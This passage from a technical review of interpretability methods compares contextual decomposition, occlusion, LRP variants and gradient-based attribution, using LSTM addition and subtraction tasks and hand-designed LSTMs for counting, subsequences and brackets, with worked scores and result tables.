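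In the worked example, the phrase now gets the full 0.762, the same as with zeroing. The words that open the gate still get nothing, although zeroing them would remove 0.724. Generalised CD could therefore overlook a word that only changes how the network treats other words, as a negation might.

Because one can choose which terms to count, one can also measure how much of a prediction comes from the biases, which belong to no word. Jumelet and colleagues tried this on a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text. They used sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, and checked whether the verb form that matched the subject scored higher. When they kept only the contributions of the gates' biases, the singular verb scored higher almost regardless of the subject. The higher-scoring verb was correct for 99.8% of sentences with two singular nouns, but for only 7%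 of sentences with two plural nouns. When they kept only the subject's contribution, it was correct for all the sentences with plural subjects. They conclude that the model treats the singular as its default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural.

They also reject putting the bias first, because this makes the bias's contribution independent of the other terms and generally larger. In the worked example, putting the bias first lowers the gate from ½ to 0.047, a change of −0.453. Averaging over both orders of bias and context gives a change of −0.249. If the constant ½ stays with the bias, its share of the gate rises from 0.047 to 0.251. Under the original rule for products, the phrase's score would then be 0.201 instead of 0.038, about five times as large.

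Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect of this choice only after reviewers had read the paper, and they report results for both versions. Their conclusion about the biases holds in both, since the biases alone favour the singular either way. But their claim that the model strongly prefers plural verbs without the biases depends on the choice. For sentences with two singular nouns, the scores without bias interactions favoured the correct singular verb in 14.8% of cases with the bias first, and in 72.7% with all orders. The first result supports a strong preference for plurals, while the second looks more like a weaker preference for the correct verb.

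### CD for convolutional networks

The original formulas apply only to LSTMs. Two groups independently extended CD to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image or a string of characters. These networks have no gates, and each filter computes a weighted sum, which splits easily into β and γ. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several values, and both methods pass on the β and γ of the value the network kept. The methods differ in how they treat biases and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

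Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, stay close to the LSTM version. They average ReLU over the orders of its terms and put the bias's contribution in γ. To test CD against a known answer, they trained a network to tell singular from plural Spanish words after adding an artificial character to the front of some of them. When the character appeared on every singular word and no plural one, the network classified the singular words perfectly, and CD gave the artificial character the highest score in every case. When the character was equally common in both classes, CD gave the highest score to other characters. The test is easy because it checks only which character ranks first, not whether the scores have the right size.

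Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, began with nearly the same rules and found that they worked badly on large image classifiers. Some scores became enormous in areas that should not have mattered. They replaced both rules:

```
weighted sum:   β' = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)
ReLU:           β' = ReLU(β),    γ' = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)
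```

The first line divides the bias between the two parts in proportion to their size. The second assigns the chosen image patch the output ReLU would produce if the patch were alone.

The new ReLU rule loses some negative evidence. If the patch contributes −1 to a unit and the rest of the image contributes 5, the patch lowers the unit's output from 5 to 4. The old rule, which averages over the two orders, gives the patch −0.5, but the new rule gives it ReLU(−1) = 0. If the patch contributes 3 and the rest −5, the unit outputs 0, yet the patch gets 3 under the new rule and 1.5 under the old one. In both cases γ is the unit's output minus the patch's score, so the two still add up to the output.

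With these rules, CD comes close to "build-up", which blanks out everything except the patch and runs the network on what remains. Singh and colleagues compared the two on a large image classifier and found similar activations in the early layers but clear differences in later ones. Differences can arise because CD gives the patch only a share of each bias and uses the whole image to determine which values max-pooling keeps.

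The evidence for the new rules is mainly visual. They gave heatmaps with less noise and more reasonable values on the large classifier, but made little difference on smaller networks. A heatmap that looks better is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Researchers have since extended CD to transformers, which again required new rules.

### Approximation error

In CD, "approximation" can refer to an error in the sum of the two parts or an error in how the output is divided between them. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, compared the sum with the network's actual output scores and found an average relative error below 0.00001. The sum is exact in theory, so this error is probably due to rounding. A small error in the sum doesn't show that the division is right, because a method that put everything in β for every phrase would pass the same check.

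The other error is in the division itself. β is not purely the phrase's own contribution, even though products with outside words have been removed from it. Saphra and Lopez point out that changing the words outside the phrase can change β, although those words should mostly influence γ. For example, in the two-term formula, a phrase term of 1 gets a contribution of 0.762 from tanh if the outside term is 0, but 0.383 if the outside term is 3.

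Whether this is a defect depends on what β is for. If the score is meant to explain one prediction, a phrase should arguably get less credit when the other words have already saturated the unit. But Jin and colleagues want to compare a phrase with its parts, and for that they need a score that stays the same when the surrounding words change. Their modified version of CD draws replacements for the neighbouring words from a language model and averages over them:

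```
β' = average over sampled contexts of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)]
```

Here h is the input to the curve in each sampled context. Jin and colleagues treat products the same way, taking the difference between the values with and without β. Without the sampling, this method would give the phrase in the worked example the full 0.762. In effect, it performs occlusion inside every layer, with a language model supplying the context. The scores therefore describe how the network treats the phrase in general rather than in this sentence, and Jin and colleagues accept that this is a more global kind of explanation.

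Saphra and Lopez instead turn the interactions into a measurement. For two groups of words A and B, they compare the β of both together with the sum of their separate β's:

```
DI(A, B) = ‖β_AB − (β_A + β_B)‖ / ‖β_AB‖
```

For the two groups in the worked example, this gives 0.724 / 0.762 = 0.95, so almost all of the effect is joint. In an LSTM trained on English, the measure tended to fall as the grammatical distance between two words grew, even among pairs equally far apart in the sentence.

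They also used CD to argue that a network had learned a rule that did not show in its predictions. They trained LSTMs on random symbols in which a certain opening symbol was always followed, a fixed number of steps later, by a certain closing symbol. In one training set, the sequences between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere. LSTMs trained on that set failed to predict the closing symbol when the sequence in between was new. But when Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, that contribution did point to the closing symbol. They concluded that the network had learned the rule but tied it to the familiar sequences. This conclusion depends heavily on CD having divided the credit correctly, because the network's predictions on those inputs were wrong.

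## Adding and subtracting two numbers

Checking whether CD divides credit correctly requires a task for which the correct scores are known. Arras and colleagues adapted theirs from the adding problem, an older test of how long a recurrent network can remember a number. Depending on the version, the network has to add the two relevant numbers in a sequence or subtract the later one from the earlier one.

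At each step the network receives a vector with two entries. The numbers that count appear in the upper entry and all the others, the fillers, in the lower one. The unused entry is zero. In this sequence of five steps, 0.9 and 0.6 count:

```
upper entry      0     0.9   0     0.6   0
lower entry      0.7   0     0.8   0     0.5
```

If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the correct output is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. Their positions are random. Every number lies between 0.5 and 1 or, for addition only, between −1 and −0.5. Arras and colleagues left out numbers near zero only to make training easier.

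They trained the networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, used 2,500 sequences of 11 or 12 steps to choose which networks to keep, and tested those on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Each test sequence therefore has 11 or 12 fillers. The three sets did not overlap because their sequences had different lengths.

The LSTM has a single hidden unit, so its whole memory is one number. The three gates and the candidate value each have four parameters: two weights for the input vector, one for the previous hidden state, and a bias. With one output weight and no output bias, the total is 17. Only about half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached the required accuracy. Arras and colleagues kept 50 networks for each task.

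### What they measured

Each method gave every step one score. For each network, Arras and colleagues computed four statistics over the test sequences:

1. the correlation between the first relevant number and its score, which should be 100%;
2. the correlation between the second relevant number and its score, which should be 100% for addition and −100% for subtraction;
3. the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that falls on the two numbers, which should be 100%;
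4. the mean squared difference between the sum of the two scores and the network's output, which should be zero.

Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so a method that gave each number half its value plus 3 would still score 100%. The error would show up only in the squared difference.

Besides occlusion with zeros, CD and gradient times input, they tested four versions of LRP. The versions differ in how they divide relevance when a gate multiplies a signal, such as the candidate value. LRP-all gives everything to the signal. LRP-half splits the relevance equally. LRP-prop divides it in proportion to the two values, and LRP-abs in proportion to their sizes without signs. If the relevance to be divided equals the product itself, the gate and the signal get these amounts:

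| Rule | Gate 0.9, signal 0.4 | Gate 0.9, signal −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 and 0.36 | 0 and −0.36 |
| LRP-half | 0.18 and 0.18 | −0.18 and −0.18 |
| LRP-prop | 0.25 and 0.11 | −0.65 and 0.29 |
| LRP-abs | 0.25 and 0.11 | −0.25 and −0.11 |

### The results

The tables give averages over the 50 networks, with standard deviations in brackets. On addition, four methods pass:

| Addition | First number (%) | Second number (%) | Share on the two numbers (%) | Squared difference |
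|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.990 (0.004) | 99.990 (0.004) | 99.82 (0.27) | 0.0002 |
| CD | 99.997 (0.002) | 99.997 (0.002) | 99.92 (0.06) | 0.00004 |
| Gradient times input | 99.960 (0.017) | 99.954 (0.019) | 99.68 (0.53) | 0.0024 |
| LRP-all | 99.995 (0.002) | 99.995 (0.002) | 99.95 (0.05) | 0.000002 |
| LRP-half | 29.0 (9.5) | 51.5 (19.9) | 54.1 (17.5) | 1.1 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 (3.6) | 10.1 (12.4) | 18.1 (4.2) | 1.3 |
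| LRP-abs | 7.0 (6.2) | 12.4 (17.4) | 18.0 (4.5) | 1.3 |

On subtraction, only gradient times input and LRP-all do:

| Subtraction | First number (%) | Second number (%) | Share on the two numbers (%) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.0 (2.0) | −69.0 (19.1) | 25.4 (16.8) | 0.05 |
| CD | −25.9 (39.1) | −50.0 (29.2) | 49.4 (26.1) | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9 (1.6) | −98.8 (0.6) | 98.3 (0.6) | 0.0006 |
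| LRP-all | 98.5 (3.5) | −99.3 (1.3) | 99.3 (0.6) | 0.0008 |
| LRP-half | 8 (15) | −29 (6) | 42 (8) | 0.05 |
| LRP-prop | 3 (5) | −8 (19) | 15 (2) | 0.04 |
| LRP-abs | 1 (8) | −23 (11) | 15 (2) | 0.04 |

A squared difference of 0.05 is large for the subtraction task because the outputs are small. A method that always gave both numbers a score of zero would have a squared difference of about 0.04 on subtraction and 1.17 on addition. So when a method fails on subtraction, its two scores are about as poor a guide to the size of the output as two zeros. A method that spread relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps would give the two numbers a share of about 15% together, which is what LRP-prop and LRP-abs give them on subtraction.

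CD does worst on the first number, where its average correlation has the wrong sign. The standard deviation of 39.1 suggests that the sign varied from network to network.

### Why order matters only in subtraction

A network can add by accumulating the upper entries in its memory and ignoring the lower ones. Order does not matter for addition, since swapping 0.9 and 0.6 leaves the sum at 1.5, but the same swap changes the difference from 0.3 to −0.3. When 0.6 arrives, a network that subtracts must therefore know whether another relevant number came before it, and it has to store both that information and the value 0.9 in a single memory cell. The gates can stay almost constant during addition, but Arras and colleagues argue that the network has to use them for subtraction.

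However, only the addition task includes negative numbers, and this second difference between the tasks may matter. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) repeat the experiment in a follow-up chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, and mention in a footnote that LRP-all can get worse on addition too when all the numbers are positive. They suspect that the gates then store the numbers. A gate's value is never negative, so it could represent 0.9 but not −0.9, and signed numbers would force the network to use the candidate value instead. Neither paper reports testing occlusion and CD on addition with only positive numbers, which would show how much of their failure is due to order.

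### A rule that makes occlusion fail

Suppose a network follows a simple rule: add the first relevant number, subtract the second, and ignore everything else, including blank steps. For 0.9 and 0.6, it outputs 0.3. If we zero the 0.9, then 0.6 becomes the first relevant number and the network outputs 0.6. If we zero the 0.6, it outputs 0.9. The occlusion scores are:

```
score of 0.9  =  0.3 − 0.6  =  −0.3      (expected  +0.9)
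score of 0.6  =  0.3 − 0.9  =  −0.6      (expected  −0.6)
```

Occlusion gives 0.9 a score with the wrong sign, even though the network follows the rule perfectly and occlusion makes no arithmetic error. The expected score compares 0.9 with a zero in the same role, where the output would be 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Occlusion instead compares 0.9 with no number, which changes the role of 0.6.

Using the Shapley value doesn't help. The number 0.9 scores 0.9 if it is included first and −0.3 if it is included second, for an average of 0.3. The other number scores 0.6 or −0.6, for an average of 0. These averages add up to the correct output of 0.3, but they are still far from 0.9 and −0.6. The error therefore comes from how "missing" is defined, not from removing only one input at a time.

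Gradient times input avoids the problem because it never removes anything. A small increase in the 0.9 raises the output by the same amount, and a small increase in the 0.6 lowers it equally, so the derivatives are 1 and −1. Multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 0.9 and −0.6.

### The trained networks fail in a different way

For any two relevant numbers n_a and n_b, the rule gives occlusion scores of n_a − 2n_b and −n_b. From these formulas and the range of the numbers, we can work out what the four statistics would be and compare them with the results:

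| Occlusion on subtraction | Under the rule | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first number | 45% | 99.0% |
| Correlation, second number | −100% | −69.0% |
| Share on the two numbers | 100% | 25.4% |
| Squared difference | 2.33 | 0.05 |

In the trained networks, occlusion tracks the first number almost perfectly and the second less closely. About three quarters of the relevance falls on the fillers, which should get none under the rule.

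The 99.0% tells us something about what the networks compute when a number is missing. An accurate network outputs n_a − n_b, so the score of the first number is:

```
score  =  n_a − (n_b + output without n_a)
```

Nothing inside the brackets depends on n_a, so any variation there lowers the correlation between n_a and its score. Since the correlation is 99%, the bracketed term must vary very little, which means the output without n_a must be close to some constant minus n_b. The networks therefore still subtract the second number when the first is removed, instead of treating it as the first number.

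The same reasoning is less conclusive for the second number. If the output after its removal did not depend on n_a, the correlation would be −71%, close to the average of −69.0%. But the standard deviation is 19.1, so the average may well combine networks that behave differently.

Here is one possible explanation. A filler fills the lower entry, so a network can recognise a relevant number by the zero in that entry. An all-zero vector would then look like a relevant number whose value is 0. Such a vector never occurs in training, because every step contains a number of at least 0.5. Imagine a network that subtracts the second number it recognises from the first and ignores any later ones. Zeroing each step of the example in turn gives these results:

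| Step set to zero | Numbers the network recognises | Output | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler 0.7 | 0, 0.9, 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| Number 0.9 | 0, 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Filler 0.8 | 0.9, 0, 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Number 0.6 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Filler 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both relevant numbers get the expected score, but one filler scores higher than either. In sequences of 13 or 14 steps, such a network would put roughly a quarter of the relevance on the two numbers, close to the reported 25.4%. But it would also give a correlation of −100% for the second number, which doesn't match the reported value. Arras and colleagues don't describe the weights their networks learned, so this mechanism is a guess that fits most of the reported results.

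It would also explain why occlusion passes on addition. An extra number with the value 0 does not change a sum.

### Proposed causes and what has been tested

Arras and colleagues suggest a cause for each failure, though their experiment measures the failures but doesn't test the causes. They say occlusion probably fails because the network always received two relevant numbers in training, and occlusion leaves it with one. They also say CD's weakness may come from saturated gates, which make its linearisation inaccurate.

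Unfamiliar inputs only partly explain why occlusion fails. The networks that add had also seen exactly two relevant numbers in every training sequence, yet occlusion gives nearly perfect scores for them. An unfamiliar input does no harm if the network handles it sensibly. For occlusion to fail, the network must also compute something that the missing vector disrupts, such as a record of which number came first.

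Occlusion can avoid the all-zero vector by replacing 0.9 with other numbers between 0.5 and 1 in the same entry and averaging the outputs. The average replacement is 0.75, so 0.9 would score 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, and 0.6 would score 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. These scores add up to 0.3 and correlate perfectly with the two numbers, positively for the first and negatively for the second. Fillers would score close to zero, since an accurate network gives nearly the same output whatever the filler is. This version of occlusion would therefore pass all four statistics on any accurate network, so the zeros probably cause the failures.

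CD's errors could come from saturation or from its rule that a product involving anything outside the chosen phrase goes to the remaining part. If fillers hold the forget gate open, this rule takes some credit from the first number each time the network reads a filler, even if CD divides every gate's value sensibly. In the addition task, biases alone can hold the gates open, so the rule would cause little error. The generalised version of CD by Jumelet and colleagues could help separate the two explanations, because it divides the gates in much the same way but lets the researcher change the rule for products. If its scores on these networks were correct, the product rule would be the more likely cause. Hao varied saturation directly, in the gates to test LRP and in the values added to the memory to test gradient methods, but left CD for future work.

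A software error is a less likely cause. Arras and colleagues used the code published by Murdoch and colleagues and corrected one line that determined where a phrase ends. They report that the correction improved CD's results in all their experiments.

### Is this a failure of occlusion?

The defence that plain occlusion accurately measures how the network reacts applies here too. If zeroing a filler changes the output from 0.3 to −0.9, the network depends on that filler, whatever the task's designers intended. But Janzing and colleagues, whose causal view supports this defence, add that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should have been instead. In this test, the alternative could be a relevant number of zero or no relevant number at all, and setting the vector to zero does not determine which one the network gets.

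Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept part of the defence. They agree that, for a given trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in output. But they object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then occludes each word with BERT's mask token. Every occluded input is then just the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. The model's prediction for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and this prediction is used to compute every word's score.

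The 50 subtraction networks support this objection. They give almost identical outputs on the test sequences, but their behaviour with zeroed vectors varies widely. Across the networks, the share of relevance that occlusion puts on the two numbers has a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for gradient times input. The networks had the same task and training settings, so most of the variation presumably comes from their random starting weights. Although networks with different internal workings may deserve different scores, occlusion's scores describe how each network responds to a zeroed vector, whereas a heatmap is supposed to explain why the network output 0.3.

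*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a similar point about a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and their product x₃. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, then x₃ is 6. Setting only x₁ to 0 gives 0, 3 and 6, a combination that can't occur. The resulting score depends on how the model extrapolates to such cases, which is undesirable in an explanation, according to the paper.

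The ground truth for the fillers is also open to question. The task has no explicit markers, but the network still has to tell relevant numbers from fillers, which it does from the layout of each vector. Arras and colleagues call these markers implicit in their follow-up chapter. Zeroing a filler removes both an irrelevant value and the signal that this step doesn't count. The value should clearly get a score of zero, but nobody can say what score the signal should get, and the same is true of an explicit marker.

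The case against occlusion is stronger for the two numbers than for the fillers. For a user who wants to know how 0.9 and 0.6 contributed to 0.3, occlusion gives unreliable scores for the second number and totals that don't match the output. The relevance it assigns to the fillers may partly reflect a real dependence on them, but a heatmap would make it look as if the values 0.7 and 0.8 had contributed to the difference.

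This kind of error also occurs with image classifiers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Covering irrelevant parts of the scan with black patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Like the fillers, those parts seem to matter because blanking them disturbs the model.

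### Two remedies tried on the subtraction task

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output scores z with a fitted linear formula, Wz + b, so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with predictions on complete ones. They find that this often works as well as retraining, and conclude that the bias is often superficial.

This method would not fix the imagined subtraction network, where zeroing the filler 0.7 gives an output of −0.9 and zeroing the filler 0.8 gives 0.9, although both should give 0.3. With a single output, the formula can only rescale and shift, so it can map both values to 0.3 only by mapping every output to 0.3, which would make all occlusion scores zero. The method can correct a general bias towards one answer, but not an error that depends on which step is missing.

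Hase and colleagues train the model on inputs with parts removed so that it becomes familiar with them. They add a copy of each training example with many words removed and keep the original label. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but made the models much more robust to missing words.

For subtraction, keeping the label makes no sense, because a network that never receives 0.9 can't compute the answer, 0.3. We would have to choose a new training target, and the occlusion score would depend on that choice. If a missing number counts as zero, the target is −0.6 and occlusion gives 0.9 its expected score of 0.9. If the remaining number moves into first place, the target is 0.6 and occlusion gives 0.9 a score of −0.3.

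### Small networks and the developers of LRP

The networks have only 17 parameters, far fewer than any used for language. Arras and colleagues see this as a strength, arguing that a method that fails on the smallest possible LSTM is generally less suited to explaining LSTMs. But the small size also helps LRP-all, one of the methods that pass. LRP-all gives all relevance to the candidate value and none to the gates, and the researchers say the candidate value has to process the numbers in these networks. LRP-all's results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, which suggests to them that the gates may then store the numbers as well. They give no figures for this decline, so it is unclear whether LRP-all would still beat occlusion and CD on a larger network.

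The researchers also have a stake in the result. Müller and Samek helped develop LRP, and they introduced LRP-all with Arras two years before the test. That is a reason to examine the design closely, but the results do not all favor LRP. Three of the four LRP rules fail even addition, gradient times input passes both tasks, and the developers themselves reported that LRP-all does worse in larger networks.

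Their chapter also contains a task on which LRP-all fails. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only if it has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM predicts the total reward from the sequence of moves. In this LSTM, the candidate depends only on the current input, the input gate depends only on what the network has stored, and there are no forget or output gates. When the agent picks up the bag, the network stores this, which opens the input gate for later coins. LRP-all gives the bag no relevance because the bag affects the prediction only through a gate. LRP-half and LRP-prop, which both failed on addition, do give it relevance. The evidence is individual example sequences rather than statistics, but the LRP rules make the reason for the result clear.

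The chapter justifies LRP-all by asking how the product of gate and signal could have been zero. A gate is never exactly zero, so the signal would have to be. The nearest such point has the same gate value and a signal of zero. Only the signal differs, so it gets all the credit. This argument takes the gate's value as given, but in the moneybag task we also want to know why the gate is open.

The ranking from the arithmetic test does not carry over to transformers either. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which a model must choose a singular or plural verb, and checked whether one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, gradient times input succeeded for 37% of sentences, against 24% for random scores. A version of LRP that gives attention weights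 no relevance, as if they were gates, reached 69%. AttnLRP, which splits products equally as LRP-half does, reached 88%. On GPT2-small, AttnLRP did slightly worse than the gate version, with 71% against 74%. AttnLRP also has its own rule for the function that produces the attention weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equal split. The expected answer comes from grammar, so a method can be marked wrong for correctly showing that the model relied on another word.

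## LSTMs whose weights were set by hand

We could only guess how the networks that learned to subtract worked. Hao chose every weight of four small LSTMs by hand, so we know how they work. If a heatmap highlights a letter that such a network doesn't use, the method is at fault.

But Hao designed the networks for letters and brackets. A vector of zeros never occurs in the tasks, so the networks' response to one is a by-product of the design, and this response causes occlusion's worst errors.

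### Three tasks and four networks

The tasks test whether a method can explain counting, links between distant letters, and nesting:

1. In the counting task, the network reads a string of a's and b's and answers "true" if there are strictly more a's than b's. The two letters should get roughly equal and opposite scores.
2. In the subsequence task, the string may contain a, b, c and d, and the answer is "true" if it contains one of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc. The two letters must come in that order but need not be adjacent, so acb is true and aaa is false. Only letters that belong to a pair should get a nonzero score.
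3. In the bracket task, the network reads the beginning of a properly nested sequence of round and square brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. After `[([]` the answer is `)`. The last unclosed bracket should get the largest score.

The counting network has one memory cell, whose value goes up for each a and down for each b. The subsequence task has two networks, one of which has seven counters. Four count how often each letter has appeared so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. After aaabbc, the first four are at 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the other three at 2, 1 and 0, all multiplied by a constant. The answer is "true" if any of the last three is above zero.

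The other network for this task imitates a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads letters. The network's memory holds only the current state and the latest letter. At every step, the forget gate erases the old entry and the network writes a new one.

The bracket network keeps a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be removed. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top bracket when it reads a closing one. It predicts the closing bracket that matches the one on top. All four networks solve their tasks perfectly.

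Hao tests five methods on these LSTMs: occlusion with zeros, gradient times input, LRP, saliency and integrated gradients. Saliency is the derivative without multiplication by the input. Integrated gradients scales all inputs together from zero to their full values, averages the derivatives along the way, and multiplies the average by the input. The version of LRP tested here gives no relevance to gates, like the LRP-all rule that passed both arithmetic tasks.

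### Scores for aaabb

The counting network is simple enough to work through by hand. Its gates are practically 1, so they drop out of the equations:

```
g_t = tanh(0.5) = 0.462 for an a,   −0.462 for a b,   0 for a vector of zeros
c_t = c_{t−1} + g_t
score for "true" = tanh(c_T)
```

Write v for 0.462. After aaabb the counter stands at 3v − 2v = v, and the score for "true" is tanh(v) = 0.432. The score for "false" is fixed at half that, 0.216, so the network correctly answers "true". Occlusion gives:

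```
without one a:   counter 0,    output 0        score  0.432 − 0      =  +0.43
without one b:   counter 2v,   output 0.728    score  0.432 − 0.728  =  −0.30
```

Hao did not test CD, but we can derive its scores from the rules of Murdoch and colleagues. Take one letter as the phrase. The biases alone hold the gates open, and CD gives the product of a phrase term and a bias to the phrase, so the letter keeps everything it adds to the counter. For an a, the relevant part of the counter is v and the remaining part is 0. For a b, the two parts are −v and 2v. Only the final tanh still has to be divided:

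```
an a:   ½ [tanh(v) + tanh(v + 0) − tanh(0)]       =  +0.43
a b:    ½ [tanh(−v) + tanh(−v + 2v) − tanh(2v)]   =  −0.36
```

The same equations give approximate scores for the other methods, which Hao shows as colours rather than numbers:

| Method | Each a | Each b | Sum over aaabb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.43 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| CD (derived) | +0.43 | −0.36 | 0.57 |
| Gradient times input | +0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
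| Integrated gradients | +0.43 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| LRP | +0.43 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

Every method in the table gets the signs right. The network counts both letters equally, but occlusion gives the b's scores that are smaller in magnitude because tanh flattens out, so moving the counter from v to 2v changes the output less than moving it from v to 0. CD averages that smaller change with the effect a b would have alone, so its score lies between −0.30 and −0.43.

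This is an easy test for CD, as addition was, because no letter opens or closes a gate for another.

Saliency fails completely, giving every letter in every string a score of zero. A letter enters the network as two numbers, (1, 0) for an a and (0, 1) for a b, and the derivatives for the two numbers are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added.

LRP works on aaabb but fails on aabbb, where the counter returns to zero after the fourth letter. LRP passes relevance backward in proportion to the network's values, so a counter at zero receives none. The first four letters therefore score zero, and the last b gets all of the −0.43.

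The score for "false" is a constant, so every method gives only zeros when we explain it. A user who wants to know why the network answered "false" for aabbb, and so explains the "false" score, gets a blank heatmap. Explaining the difference between the two scores would be better, since it depends on the letters whichever answer the network gives.

### Two networks with the same answers and different heatmaps

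The two networks for the subsequence task classify every string identically, but their heatmaps differ greatly. On the counter network, occlusion mostly behaves as expected. In acb, it gives positive scores to the a and the b, because removing either destroys the pair, and zero to the c. It misses some repeated letters, such as the two a's in aacb, because one a is enough to form the pair with b.

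On the finite-state network, a vector of zeros wipes the memory. The forget gate erases the old state as usual, but with no letter to read, the network writes nothing in its place. An empty memory is also how the network starts, so it treats the next letter as the first. Occlusion's score for a letter therefore depends only on whether the rest of the string, taken alone, gets the same answer as the whole. For aacb, which is true, this gives:

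| Letter set to zero | What the network still uses | Answer | Score for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First a | acb | true | zero |
| Second a | cb | false | positive |
| c | b | false | positive |
| b | nothing | false | positive |

The c gets a score even though it belongs to no pair, and the first a gets none even though it belongs to one. The other methods do no better. Saliency, gradient times input and LRP highlight only the last letter when used to explain the answer the network gave, and integrated gradients shows no obvious pattern.

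Two networks with different mechanisms may need different explanations, even if their outputs are always the same. The finite-state network needs a letter at the third step of aacb, because that is when it copies the information "an a has occurred" into its fresh memory, but any letter would work. A heatmap that colours the c wrongly suggests that the network used the letter's identity. Zeroing a filler in the subtraction task likewise confuses the content of a step with the signal that the step carries.

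Replacing a letter with other letters instead of zeros would separate them. Suppose we replace each letter of acb in turn with a, b, c and d, and score the letter by the fraction of replacements that make the answer false. Every replacement for the c leaves the pair ab intact, so the c scores 0. Of the four replacements for the a, only c makes the answer false, so the a scores 0.25. Two of the four replacements for the b make it false, so the b scores 0.5. Both networks would get these scores, because this version of occlusion depends only on their answers to real strings, which are identical.

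### The ablation test

Hao compared the methods quantitatively with a deletion test on both subsequence networks. The test starts with a string that is true, deletes the letter with the highest score, computes a new heatmap, and repeats until no pair remains. A good method should need few deletions. Deletion is a fair test here because any sequence of letters is a valid input, unlike an English sentence with a word missing.

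The table shows the average percentage of a string that each method deleted, over 100 random strings, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | Counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 (7.6) | 94.9 (2.9) |
| Occlusion | 61.8 (12.2) | 52.6 (11.7) |
| LRP | 64.3 (12.7) | 96.0 (2.5) |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 (14.4) | 96.0 (2.5) |
| Saliency | 97.8 (1.1) | 96.0 (2.5) |

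Deleting letters at random requires removing 96.1% of them, and the best possible choice requires removing 42.7%. Integrated gradients comes close to that optimum on the counter network. On the finite-state network, only occlusion does clearly better than chance. It also does better there than on the counter network, even though its heatmaps look right on the counter network.

In a true string, occlusion's heatmap for the finite-state network highlights an unbroken run of letters at the end, as in aacb. The run starts at the last point from which the remaining string is still true, so its first letter always forms a pair with a later one. Hao attributes occlusion's good result to its ability to find letters whose deletion destroys a pair, and the first letter of the run is one of them.

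But the design suggests that all the letters in the run have the same score. If so, the result depends on how the test breaks ties. If it deletes the earliest of the tied letters, it works backward through the string and removes only letters that pair with one it has kept. For long random strings in which the four letters are equally common, this deletes 54% on average, close to the reported 52.6%. If it deleted the last of the tied letters, it would match the 96.0% that saliency and LRP reach on this network by deleting from the end. So the 52.6% is good evidence that the run starts in a useful place, but little evidence about whether the colours on the other letters are correct.

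### Finding the matching bracket

On the stack network, occlusion highlights the matching bracket in some strings and misses it in others. In `([[([`, for example, the answer is `]`, so the last bracket should score highest, but occlusion gives it a score of zero.

The formula for the top of the stack explains this case. The network adds up the new opening bracket and the items below the current top, with larger weights for higher items, and the sign of the sum determines the new top:

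```
u = 2^k · α + Σ over j from 1 to k−1 of  2^(j−1) · h_j
```

Here k is the size of the stack, and h_j describes item j below the top. The value α is 1 for `(`, −1 for `[` and 0 for a closing bracket. When α = 0, the highest item below the old top becomes the new top, as it should when a bracket closes. A vector of zeros also has α = 0, so it acts as a closing bracket in this formula.

Zeroing the last bracket of `([[([` therefore removes both that bracket and the `(` before it, which brings the second `[` to the top. The answer is still `]`, so the score is zero. In `(([`, the same step would bring a `(` to the top and change the answer, so the last bracket would get a high score, even though the network uses it in the same way in both strings.

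LRP is the only method that gives sensible heatmaps for this network. It marks the matching bracket whenever there is one. If that bracket isn't the last symbol, LRP also gives smaller scores to the other unclosed brackets, with negative scores for those of the wrong type. This pattern follows the decreasing weights in the formula. The three gradient methods give zeros everywhere.

### What saturation does to the other methods

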